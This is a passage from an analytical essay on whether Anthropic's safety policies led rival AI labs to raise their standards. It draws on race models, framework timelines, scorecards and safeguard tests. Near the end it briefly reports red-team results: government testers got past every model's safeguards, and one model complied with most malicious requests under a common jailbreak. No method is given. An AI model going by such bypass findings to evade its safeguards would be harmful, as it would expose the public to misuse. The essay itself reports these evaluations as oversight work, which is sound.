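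*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a related model of two countries racing, in which risk compensation can reverse the benefit of a safety improvement and make a disaster more likely. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. Modeling Cooperation considers a complete reversal very unlikely in practice, at least in its own model, because a reversal requires restrictive assumptions.

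*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the benefit of safety improvements is lost because labs respond by racing faster. In its scenario, three identical labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. A larger change, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, would cut the risk to 54% even with the labs racing faster, so on these assumptions higher standards are well worth having.

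Better models can also make safety more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) calls this a safety tax. In its formula, the safety a company gets from its spending depends on that spending raised to a power, and is divided by its model's performance raised to another power. If the two exponents are equal, a company that doubles performance has to double its safety spending to stay as safe as before. A rival could adopt all of Anthropic's techniques and still become more dangerous, so a fair test of whether the rival's standards have risen would compare its safeguards with what its models can do.

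### Restraint and reputation

Several recent models represent more directly how companies respond to each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to be catastrophic. More encouragingly, UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect.

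This is probably the closest any of these models comes to a race to the top. But the commitment has to be credible, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause when safeguards aren't ready. Unlike a government project, Anthropic also has to keep up with its competitors to attract investors.

Gan finds that restraint spreads much less. When one of the three labs almost stops capability research, the other two reduce the share of their computing power that they devote to it from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas a rule imposing the same restraint on all three would lower it to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves about a quarter of what the rule would. If a lab holds back only slightly, its rivals slow down when the prize for commercial leadership is large enough compared with what each company would keep anyway, and speed up when it isn't. The threshold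 is three times that amount in a race of three labs and eight times in a race of four.

Gan's model also contains the starkest version of the critics' argument. Adding a third lab to two shortens the dangerous period from about 28 months to 18 and raises the risk from 53% to 75%. But the third lab is identical to the other two, so the comparison doesn't account for an entrant that is more careful or that others want to imitate.

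*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low enough, the companies race, and if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and mutual restraint are stable. A company's example might matter most in that middle range, since each company would hold back if it expected the other to do so. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can then build a lead before the other reacts.

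Armstrong and colleagues seem to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, since they found that information about rivals usually made the race more dangerous. But in their model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close behind gives it a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and respond. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, with each side still choosing only once, and finds that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small differences in performance largely decide the winner. In the paper's main example, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at about the point where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

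One experiment suggests that people become less careful when they are losing a race. In a race game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a player moves forward one step by developing safely or one and a half by developing unsafely, but unsafe development also raises that player's own risk of a setback. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, rather than on the size of the risk or their attitude to taking risks. If companies behave similarly, Anthropic could make a rival less careful by pulling ahead of it. However, setbacks in the game affect only the player who took the risk, so it can't show how people would behave if one player's recklessness could ruin everyone.

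Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that being first to market can be valuable enough to make companies release AI too early, but that companies may also choose to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments. So if a rival waits several months after an Anthropic launch to release its own product, it may have become more careful, or it may just be letting Anthropic find the problems.

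Reputation is the most natural way to make safety profitable. An older model, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), divides the market between teams according to their speed but gives nothing to an unsafe team that is caught. If an unsafe team worked, for example, one and a half times as fast as a safe rival, it would get 60% of the market instead of the 50% it would get by also working safely. Even if precautions cost nothing, skipping them would be more profitable unless the team had at least a one in six chance of being caught.

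Customers' demand for safety may also lead to too little investment in it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a provider that sells access to a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. The agencies suffer if the chatbot gives bad advice, so they want a safer model. The provider can charge more for a safer model, but it has to bargain over the price and doesn't capture the whole benefit, so it may invest too little. The paper covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

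### What a race to the top requires

Together these models suggest a simple rule. A rival will adopt a safeguard if what it gains is worth more than what it pays. Let c be the cost of the safeguard, h the harm to itself that the rival would avoid, and v the value of the customers and recruits it would lose by not having the safeguard. Only some of them, a fraction q, can tell whether a company has it. The rival adopts the safeguard if

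h + qv > c

Anthropic can change this decision by making customers and recruits expect the safeguard, which raises v, or by publishing a cheaper way to build it, which lowers c. It can also persuade the rival that h is larger than it thought. If the inequality would have held without these actions, the rival's safeguard is not evidence of Anthropic's influence.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard would cost a rival $100 million a year and save it $60 million in accidents and lawsuits. Anthropic then adopts the safeguard, and customers and recruits worth $70 million a year to the rival start to prefer companies that have it. If half of them can tell which companies have it, the rival would gain $95 million in total, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't adopt the safeguard. If 70% can tell, the rival would gain $109 million, so it does.

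So safety measures must either place little burden on a company or attract customers and staff. One could measure the burden by the extra computing power a safeguard uses, the launches it delays, and the harmless requests it wrongly blocks. Evidence that safety attracts people would include contracts that require a particular safeguard, bids lost for lack of one, and candidates who give it as a reason for turning down a job. If customers regularly switched to a less careful company to avoid restrictions, that would count against the race to the top. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that spend heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with the drug industry, where regulators, lawsuits and safety-conscious buyers punish carelessness, and notes that AI customers struggle to judge safety.

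Rivals, customers and recruits also have to be able to see the safeguard. Anyone can test whether a chatbot refuses to help with a bioweapon, but outsiders can't easily check how well a company protects its model weights. If Anthropic's influence works mainly through customers, safeguards that customers can test should spread faster than security measures they can't. Audits could help with those security measures if companies published the results. The White House Accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but Gan points out that it doesn't require public results.

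Finally, the careful company has to stay near the front while paying for its safeguards. If it falls behind, rivals have less reason to copy it, and it may be tempted to weaken its safeguards. One could check whether its revenue and model rankings held up after it adopted an expensive safeguard, and whether it kept the safeguard when a rival caught up. Keeping its lead wouldn't prove that safety was affordable, since a company with much better models could bear costs that its competitors couldn't.

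### How much speed-up would cancel the gain

Even if all this happened, faster development could undo the benefit. A simple formula shows how the two might balance. It is an illustration, not an estimate:

risk = (1 − s) × exp(−T/τ)

Here s is the industry's safety level, T is the number of months left to prepare before AI becomes dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and τ sets how quickly preparation reduces the risk. When τ is 24 months, every 24 months of preparation cuts the remaining risk by 63%.

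Suppose that Anthropic's example raises s from 0.80 to 0.85. The first factor falls from 0.20 to 0.15, which cuts the risk by a quarter. Losing some months of preparation cancels the gain when the second factor rises by a third:

months lost = τ × ln(0.20 / 0.15) ≈ 0.288 × τ

With τ at 24 months, that is about 6.9 months. If the world had 24 months to prepare, the risk would be 7.4% with the lower standards and 5.5% with the higher ones. If Anthropic also shortened the preparation time by three months, the risk would be 6.3%, still below 7.4%. If it shortened the time by a year, the risk would be 9.1%, and the world would have been safer with the lower standards and the full 24 months.

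The answer depends heavily on τ:

| τ (months) | Lost preparation that cancels the gain (months) |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 6.9 |
| 48 | 13.8 |

When τ is short, each month of preparation does a lot of good, so losing one does a lot of harm. Gan assumes a month of safety research cuts later danger by about 8%, which corresponds to a τ of about 11.6 months and a break-even point of 3.3 months. The comparison is rough because the labs in Gan's model also face danger while they wait, since powerful models are already in use. Someone who thinks preparation achieves little until researchers have more advanced models to study would choose a much longer τ and worry less about Anthropic speeding up AI development.

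The starting level of safety also matters. A five-point rise from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the risk, and with τ at 24 months, it would take a loss of almost 17 months to cancel that gain. A loss of only two and a half months would cancel a rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

The calculation should include only the part of each change that Anthropic caused. If s would have reached 0.825 without Anthropic, because METR and governments were pushing for the same safeguards, the break-even loss is 3.7 months instead of 6.9. Estimating the speed-up likewise requires measuring how much the pace of development changed and judging how much of that change would have happened anyway.

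### What the models leave out

The biggest gap is that no model described here includes both catastrophe and customers who reward safety, and the race to the top needs both. The models by Gan and by Armstrong and colleagues include catastrophe, but no company in them wins customers by being safe. Tsoy's model includes those customers but leaves out catastrophe. So it is unclear whether demand from businesses for a chatbot that won't embarrass them would also push AI companies to protect their model weights or keep a dangerous AI under control.

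Many of the models also have a finish line, but an article in Lawfare argues that real AI competition has none, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market. If so, losing the lead for a few months harms a careful company less than it does in the models. The article adds that knowledge leaks, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down. Real leaks take time, so labs still have a reason to race, even though the leaks help rivals catch up.

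Most of the numbers are also assumptions. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses how strongly speed affects the commercial prize so that the labs race at the assumed pace. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, a rule binding all the labs would cut the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. Nobody has measured s, τ, or the inputs needed to tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

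## Safety frameworks: who published them, when, and what they require

Nobody can directly measure how careful the AI industry is, so people who want to know whether its standards have risen usually start with published safety frameworks. The frameworks are dated and public, and Anthropic cites their spread as evidence that the race to the top worked. But a company can publish a good framework without following it.

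### Who published, and when

The dates below come from the companies' own pages and from two running lists by METR, *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and *Published company policies*. The last column shows which companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later.

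| Company | First framework | Main later versions | Signed the Seoul pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024, March 2025, May 2025, and five in 2026, beginning with 3.0 in February | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025, September 2025, April 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | | Yes |
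| Amazon | February 2025 | | Yes |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | Yes |
| Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Nvidia | By December 2025 | | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), MiniMax, 01.AI | None | | Yes |
| Mistral, Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute | None | | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | None | | No |

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework is dated 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's RSP (OpenAI, 2023), and Google DeepMind's framework followed on 17 May 2024, eight months after the RSP. Anthropic says that both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, which is fair for OpenAI but less accurate for Google DeepMind. No other large American developer published a framework for another nine months, and then four did so in the same month. No Chinese developer in the table has a framework.

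### Explanations that don't need Anthropic

METR was promoting safety frameworks before any company had one. That could explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs, but it doesn't explain why most of the industry waited until 2025.

Governments were also pressing AI companies on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the same voluntary commitments to the White House as Anthropic. For the AI summit it hosted that November, the UK government collected links to companies' safety policies, including Amazon's and Meta's, and suggested processes that such policies might cover. This pressure probably gave OpenAI a reason to publish its framework in December, but it can't be the whole reason OpenAI moved so quickly, because Amazon and Meta faced the same pressure and didn't publish frameworks of this kind until February 2025.

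OpenAI may have published its framework before Amazon because its models were more advanced and it expected dangerous capabilities sooner, or because METR's pitch persuaded it. But OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic for many of the same researchers, while Amazon mostly wasn't. The dates are weak evidence for the race to the top, because if Amodei is right about recruiting, Anthropic's closest competitor for staff should have responded first.

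The timing of Google DeepMind's framework is harder to credit to Anthropic, because Google DeepMind published it four days before the Seoul summit opened, and Google was one of the sixteen companies that signed the pledge there. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed.

The deadline for the Seoul pledge was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks that month. If each had picked a month at random from the 17 since the RSP, the chance that all four would pick February 2025 is about 1 in 84,000. Companies don't choose dates at random, but it's hard to believe that Anthropic's example rather than the deadline determined when these four acted. Google DeepMind (2025) also updated its framework that month and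 called the Seoul commitments an important step towards common standards.

Six of the twenty signatories, including Mistral and Z.ai, still had no framework by December 2025, and two more, IBM and Samsung, had published only narrower documents. Signing a pledge with a deadline was evidently not enough to make a company publish. But every company that did publish was a signatory, and Anthropic's example alone doesn't seem to have led any company outside the pledge to publish.

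Anthropic may also have influenced the pledge. Three working frameworks made it much easier for governments to ask everybody for one, and Amodei had recommended RSPs to governments at the UK summit six months earlier. If so, Anthropic helped bring about the frameworks of February 2025, though through governments rather than through competition for customers and staff. That would be a real achievement, but it would be little evidence of whether rivals raise their standards when no government asks them to.

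Laws are the most likely explanation for many of the recent changes. California and the European Union now expect frontier developers to have frameworks, and Anthropic published a separate one for legal compliance in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the new requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Both companies had to satisfy the same two laws, so OpenAI's later publication doesn't show that it copied Anthropic.

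### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks twelve frameworks for nine elements, as they stood in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | |
| Provisions for accountability | 12 | |
| Provisions for updating the policy | 12 | |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
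| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

So most companies adopted the RSP's basic if-then design, and their frameworks sometimes resemble it in the details too. Anthropic's first threshold for biological and chemical weapons was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. OpenAI's equivalent is a model that gives meaningful help to "novices", whom it also defines as people with a basic technical background. The companies probably didn't choose this definition in complete ignorance of each other, but they might both have taken it from METR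 or from the biosecurity experts who advise the whole industry.

Other frameworks have a similar outline but cover different risks. Google DeepMind's framework covers misalignment and harmful manipulation, which Anthropic's thresholds at the time did not, while Meta's original framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's deals mostly with everyday problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs, so it adds to the number of frameworks but does little about catastrophic risk.

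Comparing individual practices may reveal more about Anthropic's influence. If rivals were copying Anthropic in particular, they should also have adopted the features that distinguish its policy from the general idea of a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, makes this possible to check by scoring the same twelve companies on 65 criteria.

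Anthropic promised in its first RSP to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees compliance with the policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. More than two years later, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% on this criterion, while nine companies scored zero and no other company scored above 25%. Anthropic also scored 75% for having an oversight body outside its board of directors, and ten of its eleven peers scored zero. It was the only company to promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns.

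Rivals adopted the parts that METR and governments were also recommending, but largely did not adopt Anthropic's own additions. We would expect this if common causes explain most of the adoption. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an unusual corporate structure is much harder to copy than a list of thresholds, and a company may have an executive with this job without mentioning it in its framework. Anthropic hasn't copied much from its rivals either. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and advises management, while Anthropic, which has no standing equivalent, scored 10%.

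### Scoring the frameworks

Three groups publish scores that go beyond counting documents. The first is SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues used criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, covering how a company finds risks, decides which are acceptable, and deals with them, and who is in charge. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and they gave lower scores to vague promises such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%.

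Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion. This is a useful yardstick for a race to the top, because a race that worked perfectly would bring every company close to that score. The typical company is 33 points short, and Anthropic is 17 points short. The gap is widest in governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would score 75% and the median is 20%. Copying should be easiest there, since banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades.

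SaferAI's ratings are hard to compare over time because its method changed. Its first ratings took account of everything a company had published, including research papers, while the 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) says that Meta's score rose from 14% to 22% in a year, while Anthropic led with 35%. Some of Meta's rise may reflect the new method, but Meta also made a real change between the two ratings by publishing its framework.

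The second scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers more than frameworks. In July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling superhuman AI. The table shows these grades beside the scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade for framework, July 2026 | Framework score from SaferAI, 2025 |
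| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | No framework |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | D- | No framework |
| xAI | F | D | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | No framework |

In about half a year, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. If Anthropic was raising its rivals' standards during those months, the effect was too weak to show in the grades. Part of the decline could be due to two new indicators, which cover military uses of AI and how companies respond to serious incidents. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, so the experts had less information. The standard itself is arguably rising too, because the models of 2026 may need stronger safeguards than those of 2025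 did.

The agreement between the two scorecards is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks and much of the evidence from SaferAI. The institute's own experts did the grading, but if SaferAI misread a policy, both scorecards could repeat the error.

The third scorecard shows the steepest fall. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But the researchers made several indicators stricter that year and scored four of the thirteen companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). If, to use invented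 numbers, the four newcomers averaged 20 points and the other nine averaged 49, the overall average would be 40, and adding the newcomers would account for half of the fall. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by describing inadequate safeguards in detail.

### Whether companies follow them

None of these scorecards can show whether companies do what their frameworks require. Stelling and colleagues took the documents at face value. They warn that a company with strong internal practices and a short document might score too low, and one that writes detailed promises and breaks them would score too high. The Future of Life Institute also looks at conduct, but mostly has to assume companies' own reports are true. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, so the institute can't assess that.

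Outsiders can occasionally see a breach. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers normally report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyberattack threshold in xAI's draft framework, which set specific limits on capabilities. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version the following month, but a count of companies with frameworks would have included xAI throughout.

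OpenAI's framework, however, seems to affect at least some of its decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. That level requires safeguards even during development, so OpenAI, like Anthropic at ASL-4, had a commercial reason not to declare it. The announcement does not show that the safeguards OpenAI then applied were good enough.

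Independent audits could show in more cases whether companies keep their promises. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had committed to roughly annual third-party reviews of whether it had followed its own procedures, but not of whether the result was safe. OpenAI had promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not an audit of its compliance with the framework as a whole. Nobody outside these companies can currently say how often they keep their promises.

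### When standards fall

If rivals follow Anthropic when it tightens its policy, they might also follow when it loosens the policy. The reasoning that credits Anthropic with the spread of safety frameworks also applies to the spread of exceptions to them.

Several companies now allow themselves to do less on safety if their competitors do less. OpenAI introduced such a clause in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk". Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would change its requirements only after confirming that the risks really had changed, acknowledging the change in public and checking that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards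 stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic allowed exceptions based on competitors' behavior before OpenAI did, though people often treat OpenAI's clause as the moment when the race to the top reversed. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic's original policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to any case in which a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Meta's framework of February 2025 set its highest threshold at models that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might not count. OpenAI's clause followed in April. In September, Google DeepMind began allowing itself to justify a release partly by how little risk it added to what competitors were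 already creating.

Anthropic was the first of the four companies to adopt an exception for cases where others race ahead, and its rivals followed within a year. Anthropic offers the same kind of evidence for having spread safety frameworks in the first place, and that evidence has the same weakness in both cases. All four companies could have taken the exception from METR's 2023 proposal, which recommended one, and every company has an obvious reason of its own to want it. A reader can consistently accept both sequences as evidence of Anthropic's influence or dismiss both, but not accept only the one that flatters Anthropic.

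Each of these exceptions is fairly reasonable on its own, since withholding a dangerous model may protect nobody if a similar one is already available to everyone. But together they make each company's standard depend on the others'. Once one company lowers its safeguards, the extra risk from a second company doing the same looks smaller, which makes it easier for a third to follow. Stelling and colleagues warn that the whole industry could weaken its standards this way without any one company making a large change.

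Some companies have weakened their frameworks without mentioning competitors. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" show them unredacted documents. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and now says only that it may do so. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework removed the names of the internal councils responsible for the policy and replaced a numerical threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI research, with the word "substantially". But it also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers.

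### Version 3.0 of the RSP

Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its safety framework on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund describe lesser-known changes in the same version. Anthropic had committed that, once its models reached a certain level, its security would be strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their weights. It now only recommends this to the industry. It also dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to argue that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold is for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

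Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. A company that waits for others before adopting its strongest safeguards is not leading a race to the top in those safeguards, even if it leads in other areas.

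In its defense, Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, and it explained its reasons for the revision at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done. It added Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some models it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it will publicly grade itself. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

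They also said that other companies might respond by publishing Risk Reports and roadmaps of their own, or might treat Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their commitments and add nothing in return. This is about as close to a prediction as this subject offers, and it can be compared with several revisions made over the next few months.

Meta came first with *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (8 April 2026), which introduced a new framework covering more kinds of risk, together with a Safety & Preparedness Report on its Muse Spark model. The report is the closest thing to a copy of Anthropic's Risk Reports, though it covers one model rather than the overall risk from everything the company runs. Williams and Freund note that new rules in California and Europe call for much of the same information, so Meta may have had those rules in mind.

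Meta also seems to have followed Anthropic in weakening its safety commitments. In its original framework, Meta said it would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not reduce the risk. By July the *AI Safety Index* had found that Meta had backslid on this commitment. If Meta made this change in its April revision, it did so six weeks after Anthropic's. That is quick for a large company to rewrite a policy, so Meta may already have been planning the change, and Anthropic's decision may at most have made it less embarrassing.

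Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised on 17 April, fits neither prediction well. It is stricter in some ways than the previous version. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, praises new thresholds that require a response before a model becomes severely dangerous, and stronger protection against theft by insiders. But Google DeepMind did not introduce Risk Reports, and the framework's new section on governance doesn't say who can block a release.

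The *AI Safety Index* also says that Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause, but it's unclear when this happened. METR still counted version 3.0 of the company's framework, from September 2025, among those with conditions for halting development. Either Google DeepMind removed those conditions in April, after Anthropic's change, or the index's experts read the same vague wording less generously than METR did. Only the first explanation would provide some evidence that Anthropic's retreat spread.

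Version 3.0 can't have prompted OpenAI's exception, which OpenAI had adopted ten months earlier. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that all four companies had weakened their commitments. Most of that erosion was under way before February 2026, and Anthropic joined a trend it may have helped to start in 2024. One of the index's experts still blamed Anthropic, writing that its retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

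### The promise to match rivals

Version 3.0 contains one commitment designed for a race to the top. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to promise the same.

The promise could make rivals safer even though it binds only Anthropic. A company considering an expensive safeguard has to worry that its competitors will save the money and use it to get ahead. If it knows that Anthropic will adopt the safeguard too, it has less to lose. The effect would be stronger if every frontier company made the promise, because then any of them could raise the whole industry's standard by moving first. But companies that have all promised to match each other can also all wait for someone else to move. One of them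 still has to act without being sure that the rest will follow, as Anthropic did with the original RSP.

The conditions leave Anthropic a lot of discretion, because it decides what counts as strong evidence and a similar cost. Companies also keep the details of their security secret. Google DeepMind's new measures against insiders could test the conditions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether their ASL-3 standard was supposed to stop sophisticated employees from stealing model weights, and he thinks that would have been unrealistic in the time available. If Google DeepMind has managed to prevent such theft at reasonable expense, Anthropic should be working to catch up, and its next Risk Reports would be the natural place to say so.

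## Safeguards in use and rivals' responses to Anthropic's moves

A company can write a good safety framework and ignore it, but a safeguard on a released model costs money every day it runs. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that the classifiers they were developing against chemical and biological misuse needed about 24% more computing power and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or about one in 260. A biologist who gets several of these refusals in an afternoon may well switch to a competitor, so a company that leaves the filter on risks losing customers.

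Outside experts can also test a released model's safeguards by spending a week trying to get dangerous help from it and reporting how far they got. Nobody can test a promise to pause until the conditions for pausing are met. The security of model weights, which ASL-3 also covers, is still hard for outsiders to check.

### How to measure a match

Arguments about the race to the top would be more informative if people asked how long rivals took to follow Anthropic, how closely they matched what it did, and whether the slowest developer responded at all. People usually ask only whether rivals followed.

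The time to match should run from the later of two dates: the day Anthropic's safeguard became public (A) and the day the rival's own model first needed one (N). If the rival's safeguard went into use on day R, then

lag = R − max(A, N)

Suppose Anthropic adopts a safeguard in January, a rival's model becomes dangerous enough to need it in June, and the rival adds it in July. The rival's lag is one month, not six, because its models didn't have the dangerous ability before June.

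A rival may act soon after Anthropic without imitating it, because a conscientious company would act as soon as its own model became dangerous. Imitation is more likely if rivals respond faster to Anthropic's moves than to other companies', or if they act before their own rules require it.

Checking whether a rival has a similar safeguard is easier than measuring whether it is as strong as Anthropic's. For filters, one could compare how many hours experts need to get past them and how many harmless requests they block. If experts need 40 hours to get past Anthropic's filter and 10 to get past a rival's, the rival's is much weaker, but both companies would count equally in a tally of those with biological safeguards.

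The slowest developer matters more for some risks than for others. A terrorist can choose which model to use, so the danger of misuse depends mostly on the least protected model that is capable enough. If three rivals match a safeguard after 2, 3 and 20 months, the average delay is about 8 months, but a terrorist can use a model without the safeguard for 20 months. With loss of control, each company's models are a separate hazard, so a company that improves its own precautions removes some of the risk even if another company does nothing.

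### What independent tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that its experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested, but that doing so was becoming harder. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. This is some of the best evidence that standards rose in practice. The institute didn't say which companies made the two models, so the result can't show who was leading whom.

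A US government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The agency may have political reasons to find fault with Chinese AI, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can repeat the test on its models.

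Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI found that Claude resisted jailbreaks somewhat less well than its own o3 and o4-mini models. Anthropic found that two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped with simulated misuse more readily than Claude or o3 did. Neither company is a neutral judge, but each published some results that favored its competitor. The companies had switched off some of the external filters for these tests, so the results reflect how the models were trained more than how well safeguards such as Anthropic's classifiers work.

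Together these results suggest that the leading American companies had reached a broadly similar standard by late 2025 and that DeepSeek had not. They don't support the idea that Anthropic was far ahead on everything and causing the others to improve.

A company can prepare for a test if it knows the questions, which is a problem for such comparisons. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to make private benchmarks more trustworthy by running them in cryptographically secure environments. If outsiders could run secret tests on several companies' models this way, the strength of a match would be much easier to measure. Google DeepMind announced the pilot in August 2026, so this is a case of a rival improving outside testing without Anthropic having done it first.

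### Biological safeguards after May 2025

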